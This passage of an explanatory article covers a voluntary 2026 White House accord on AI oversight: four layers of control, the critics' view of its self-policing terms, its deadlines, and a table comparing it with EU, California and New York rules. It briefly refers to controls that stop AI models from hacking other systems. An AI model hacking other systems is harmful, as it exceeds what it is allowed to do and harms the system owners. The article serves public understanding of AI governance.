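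Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

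The accord corrects one flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments by requiring outside review. It repeats another, because the auditors report to the board and none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty.

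The companies did accept some deadlines afterwards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. Early in 2027, outsiders will be able to check whether the companies have hired the auditors, but they may not be able to see what the auditors found.

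The accord only partly fits the theory that firms make voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, which is an odd statement for a pledge meant to do that. Its timing suits an administration that prefers self-policing to state rules, and its signatories already face binding duties in Europe and California.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who sees the evidence | Penalty |
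|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Never withdrawn | Anyone, if the company publishes it | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary; eight of 20 signatories have no published framework for frontier AI | Anyone, if the company publishes it | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
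| California's frontier AI act | In force since January 2026 | The public and state officials | Up to US$1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 | State officials | Set by the act |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill before Congress | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary; first deadline on 31 December | Each company's board and its chosen auditor | None |
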